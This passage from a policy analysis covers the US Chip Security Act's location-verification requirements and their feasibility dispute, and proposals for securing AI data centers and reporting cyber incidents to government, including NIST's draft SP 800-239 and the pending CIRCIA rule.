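The bill has become more flexible over time, and its timeline has lengthened. The July 2025 draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), already allowed audits and company certifications as alternatives to technical tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The revised version gave Commerce a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips, instead of the original 180 days, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

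The most recent full text is Congressman Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered on June 28 as an addition to the House defense bill. Commerce would assess the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within a year. From then on, an AI chip for data centers would need a "chip security mechanism" whenever someone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The requirement appears not to cover chips that are already installed abroad and stay with their owner.

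A mechanism does not have to involve timing, or even technology. Any of the following can qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chip is supposed to be;
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed messages to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern.

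Inspections or company attestations could therefore satisfy the law on their own if Commerce decides they allow reliable verification. For an attestation, a US company has to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

This flexibility makes sense for data centers that are deliberately cut off from the internet, where a landmark could not reach the chips. But it means Commerce could implement the Chip Security Act without using anything Brass and Aarne proposed. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly notes that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, and someone who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. The alleged Supermicro smugglers prepared by setting up dummy servers.

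A clause near the end of the bill says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs changes to the hardware. This is weaker than a prohibition because it leaves Commerce's powers under other laws as they are.

Brass and Aarne's case for deterrence relied on a chip registry, but the bill permits Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and current user without requiring it to. The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Huizenga's June text lets the rule omit this requirement. Without such reports, investigators might never learn of a failed check.

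After consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days beforehand.

### The dispute over feasibility

Supporters argue that the existing controls do not work without a way to check on chips after a sale. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would make the controls more effective and the chips harder for China to get. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, called the bill "urgently needed" after a smuggling indictment and said it would require location verification. The bill he was describing would require this only in a loose sense, because an audit could be enough.

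Chip companies have objected mainly over trust and feasibility. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that foreign customers will avoid chips they believe the US government can monitor or switch off. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and the company has responded that they contain no kill switches or backdoors and should not. Neither timed replies nor the bill requires a kill switch or a backdoor. Customers may not make that distinction, though, and if enough of them switched to Huawei, the United States would have tracking on chips that fewer people buy. Huawei's chips were still far behind in quality and quantity when Transformer compared them, which limits how quickly customers could switch.

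The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it had joined other trade groups in asking for a full technical review before any legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, responds that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia has called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". It says that demanding proof at a global scale before the law takes effect creates a Catch-22, since such proof requires deployment.

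Foster says Nvidia is more confident in private. He says its representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the November interview with MIT Technology Review in which he said this. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one side's account, from a sponsor of the bill, but it fits what Nvidia has said and built.

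The trade groups are right that nobody has tested the method at scale or against people trying to cheat. Their claim that it is "infeasible" is harder to defend, because the current bill accepts audits, which companies already carry out, and starts with the kind of review the groups asked for. The stronger objection is that a feasible check may not be secure, and neither the H100 prototypes nor Foster's account settles that.

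Nvidia has meanwhile begun to track chips itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Because the software was optional, it was unlikely to catch customers with something to hide. Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neocloud" customers (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, and that it could track processors for US government audits. The requirement would presumably cover a company like Megaspeed. Brass and Aarne had suggested in 2024 that chip makers take the initiative and start with the chips at greatest risk of diversion.

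### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not law, and its best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. The House passed its version of the NDAA on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In July, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the NDAA: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

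On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. In the same story, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

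As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the provisions on audits, records and reporting may still change. If the June deadlines survive and Trump signs the bill this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. Stronger ones could take until the end of 2030, because the bill allows two years to assess them and two more to require them. Foster does not intend to wait that long and plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require a license to operate an advanced chip and require that the license be checked before the chip could connect.

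## Securing AI data centers and reporting risks to government

Location verification can show that a chip is in a permitted country, but not whether someone has broken into the data center and copied the AI model that runs there. Brass, who came to AI policy from cybersecurity, addressed that problem with Erich Grunewald in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. The report is probably from mid-2025 or later, because its undated online summary mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that got its name in June 2025.

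Grunewald and Brass define AI data center security as the parts of security that depend on how companies plan, build and operate these facilities. The definition excludes choices about how to develop or deploy the models. Much of the report relies on expert judgment, since they drew on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

### The case for acting early

Their argument has four premises: companies are building AI data centers very quickly, security costs less to add at the design stage, foreign states will attack the data centers, and companies will spend too little on protection if left alone. If all four hold, governments should act before most of the buildings are finished.

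According to Grunewald and Brass, the US companies building AI data centers raised their spending on physical assets by 40% from 2022 to 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They expect energy shortages and slow permits to push many of the new sites outside the West, where they think security will be worse. Lava Labs concluded that companies are building AI data centers faster than they are securing them, SecurityWeek reports. This pace is also a problem for any remedy that takes years to write, because many data centers could be built before it is ready.

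On the second premise, in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) agree that security built in from the start lowers the cost of later fixes, but they give no figures. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that the price of components does not rule out retrofitting an existing site with defenses against leaks. That weakens the claim that some protections must be installed at the outset. It is weaker evidence about the total cost of retrofitting, because an operator may also have to rebuild rooms or take chips out of service.

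For the third premise, Grunewald and Brass cite Chinese state-sponsored groups that broke into critical US networks and stayed undetected for months or years. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither data centers nor AI companies could keep a state from stealing their models. It cited a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses, one of which the company allegedly left open for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims "appear outdated". The breaches and the report are good evidence that states have the means, and the motive is obvious. But Grunewald and Brass also say that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems, which makes it doubtful that a standard for private companies would stop a determined state.

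The fourth premise is a standard economic argument that companies will spend too little on security because they do not pay for the harm a breach can do to national security and to their competitors. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND likewise judged that adequate security would take investment well beyond the current trajectory. The argument does not establish how much more companies should spend. Companies also have their own reason to protect their models, since a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

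The most serious objection to the plan as a whole is the burden it would place on companies, at least for the highest levels of protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says that companies can already build very secure facilities for running models with proven technology. But the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make such facilities unsuitable for general use, and a company that accepted those limits when its rivals did not would fall behind. The objection has little force against a basic standard built on current good practice, which would be far less burdensome.

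### Three neglected threats

Grunewald and Brass focus on threats that are specific to AI hardware, require the skills of a state, and involve several suppliers, so that no single company is clearly responsible for defending against them.

One risk is a side-channel attack. Working electronics give off electromagnetic signals and draw varying amounts of power, and an attacker who measures these can sometimes infer secrets such as encryption keys. AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and independent researchers have trouble checking because the designs are not public.

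Another risk is supply chain tampering, in which an attacker alters a component before anyone installs it. The component can be as ordinary as a cable or part of the cooling system. Grunewald and Brass consider parts made in China especially risky but do not assume that parts from elsewhere are safe.

The third threat is theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it. But the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so they are impossible to memorize and hard to send out unnoticed.

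Slower data transfer gives the defender more time to detect a theft. By a simple calculation that is not from the data center report, sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. At the slower speed, the thief has to go unnoticed for three months, and the developer may have released a better model by then.

Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason, according to Rinberg and four co-authors. The limits are practical because a model's text output is tiny compared with its weights. A one-megabit-per-second connection can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain English every second. But a service with a thousand times that output would need a gigabit per second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could again steal the weights in hours. The limit also has to cover every connection out of the building,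 including the separate networks administrators use to manage the machines.

Brass, now a technical researcher at RAND, co-wrote *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to protect the ideas behind AI models. Some of the most valuable techniques are so compact that file size gives them no protection, and they could leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Protecting them against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and limits on travel and communication. According to the report, these measures would probably disrupt daily work more than protecting model weights would. A stolen technique is only useful to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to apply it, so export controls on chips can reduce the damage from a theft.

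### Four recommendations

Grunewald and Brass address Western governments in general and then name US agencies that could carry out each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Proposed US lead | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a security standard for AI data centers | NIST's Computer Security Division, with CAISI, the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and industry | Start with current best practices, then add levels that can withstand capable states |
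| Fund research on neglected defenses | Defense Department, through its research agency DARPA | Create two program manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains |
| Share intelligence on cyber incidents and near misses | Department of Homeland Security | Cover relevant AI data centers under a forthcoming federal reporting rule |
| Move supply chains for key components out of China | Commerce Department, with Homeland Security and Defense | Map where the components come from, then discourage Chinese sourcing |

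The last recommendation would also use export controls to discourage Chinese components. Commerce could do this through the licenses it grants for chip exports, or through Validated End User authorizations, which let approved foreign customers receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. A data center abroad that wanted US chips would then have a reason to replace its Chinese suppliers. Replacing them could slow construction, so it makes sense to map the dependencies first.

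### A new standard or an addition to old ones

Grunewald and Brass say that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers. In *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the think tank New America also found no separate cybersecurity requirements for them. It is less clear whether they need their own standard. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used standards with the needs of data centers that train advanced models and found that many existing rules still apply. It recommends adapting them through "overlays", which add to or adjust an established list of security measures for a particular setting.

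This is a good objection to writing a standard from scratch, but it supports most of what Grunewald and Brass want. The Foundation for American Innovation found gaps in the protection of model files and hardware supply chains, and said current data center standards rarely require enough control of emissions outside classified facilities. A phased standard that begins with existing practice could be an overlay.

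NIST published its draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026 and accepted comments until September 25. One of its two authors works in the Computer Security Division and the other at CAISI, the two bodies that Grunewald and Brass had put first. This does not show that their report influenced the draft. Guo and Tomlinson refer to the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

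The draft analyzes threats and gives basic recommendations, as groundwork for later guidelines. It divides the computing environment into zones for computing, data storage, outside access and management. The threats it covers include insiders, compromised firmware, customers who share hardware, and distillation, in which someone queries a model many times and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Distillation doesn't require the model's weights, so limits on large file transfers would not prevent it.

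Of the three neglected threats, weight theft gets the most attention in Guo and Tomlinson's draft. They recommend close monitoring and say that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves. They describe tampering with hardware but leave supply chain security outside the draft's scope, along with the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, and personnel. A related effort is to cover those topics. They mention side channels only in passing and do not discuss physical emissions.

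The draft therefore begins to address the first recommendation, but it lacks the levels of protection that Grunewald and Brass proposed. It is also voluntary, though the law firm Wiley points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became requirements for federal contractors and that this one could too. Other groups are working on the higher levels. NIST's July workshop agenda (2026) lists a RAND standard called SL3 and an overlay from the SL5 Task Force meant to protect against attacks by states. Companies may soon have several overlapping documents to choose from.

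### Who should report what

Brass had already worked on what AI companies should tell governments. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from April 2024, Kolt, Brass and colleagues propose that developers of the most capable models report regularly on their systems, and they sort the information by who should receive it. Three of the paper's ten authors did their work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report.

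Only governments would see details of development and deployment, such as upcoming training runs, hardware and data center locations. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about safeguards, and about risks and harms, including safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and "near misses" (harms that almost happened). An appendix on cybersecurity calls for complete reports on outside breaches of model weights or training infrastructure, and on leaks by insiders.

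Companies have good reasons not to report risks voluntarily. Kolt and colleagues list the loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors will stay silent. They note that a duty to disclose test results could even discourage rigorous testing. The main incentive they propose is that a developer receives safety information from others only if it contributes its own. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith.

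Developers and outside experts could receive some reports with the company's name removed to protect its reputation, while trusted government bodies would still see the name. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may be able to guess the company from the tests it ran, which seems likely when only a few companies build such models. If reporting became law, they would protect companies from liability arising from their reports but penalize false or negligent reports.

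The bigger weakness is the security of the government bodies that receive the reports. They would hold lists of known software vulnerabilities and the locations of training sites, which a foreign intelligence service would want. Kolt and colleagues require recipients to have strong information security, but Grunewald and Brass's point that government systems are often breached applies here too. Splitting the information among agencies, which the 2024 paper also suggests, would limit the damage from any one breach.

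The later data center report proposes collecting much less information, mainly about cyber incidents and near misses. It also proposes that governments give more in return by sharing declassified intelligence about threats. Grunewald and Brass give the example of OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was a lone actor with no link to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have been better able to judge whether such a link existed.

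The 2024 paper treats embarrassment as an obstacle to reporting and proposes anonymity, whereas the data center report presents it as a possible incentive for companies to improve their security. A system could combine these approaches by telling the government which company had the breach but withholding the name from competitors. The pressure on the company would then come mostly from officials rather than customers.

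### What US rules now require

When Kolt and colleagues wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The federal reporting rule that Grunewald and Brass want to use is not yet in force. Congress called for it in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a version in April 2024. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still under review on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report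 incidents to CISA. Private companies may report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure. Companies may still have duties under other agencies' rules.

Once the rule takes effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Whether AI data centers will count as covered depends on the final text. Even if data centers are covered, the rule may not apply to near misses, since the 72-hour deadline applies to incidents that a company believes have occurred.

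Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower rule that fits better with other federal requirements. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the requirements fit together, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A narrower rule would be easier on companies but might leave out the AI data centers that Grunewald and Brass want it to cover. Reporting from those data centers would then depend on voluntary sharing and on federal contract requirements, which bind only companies that do business with the government.
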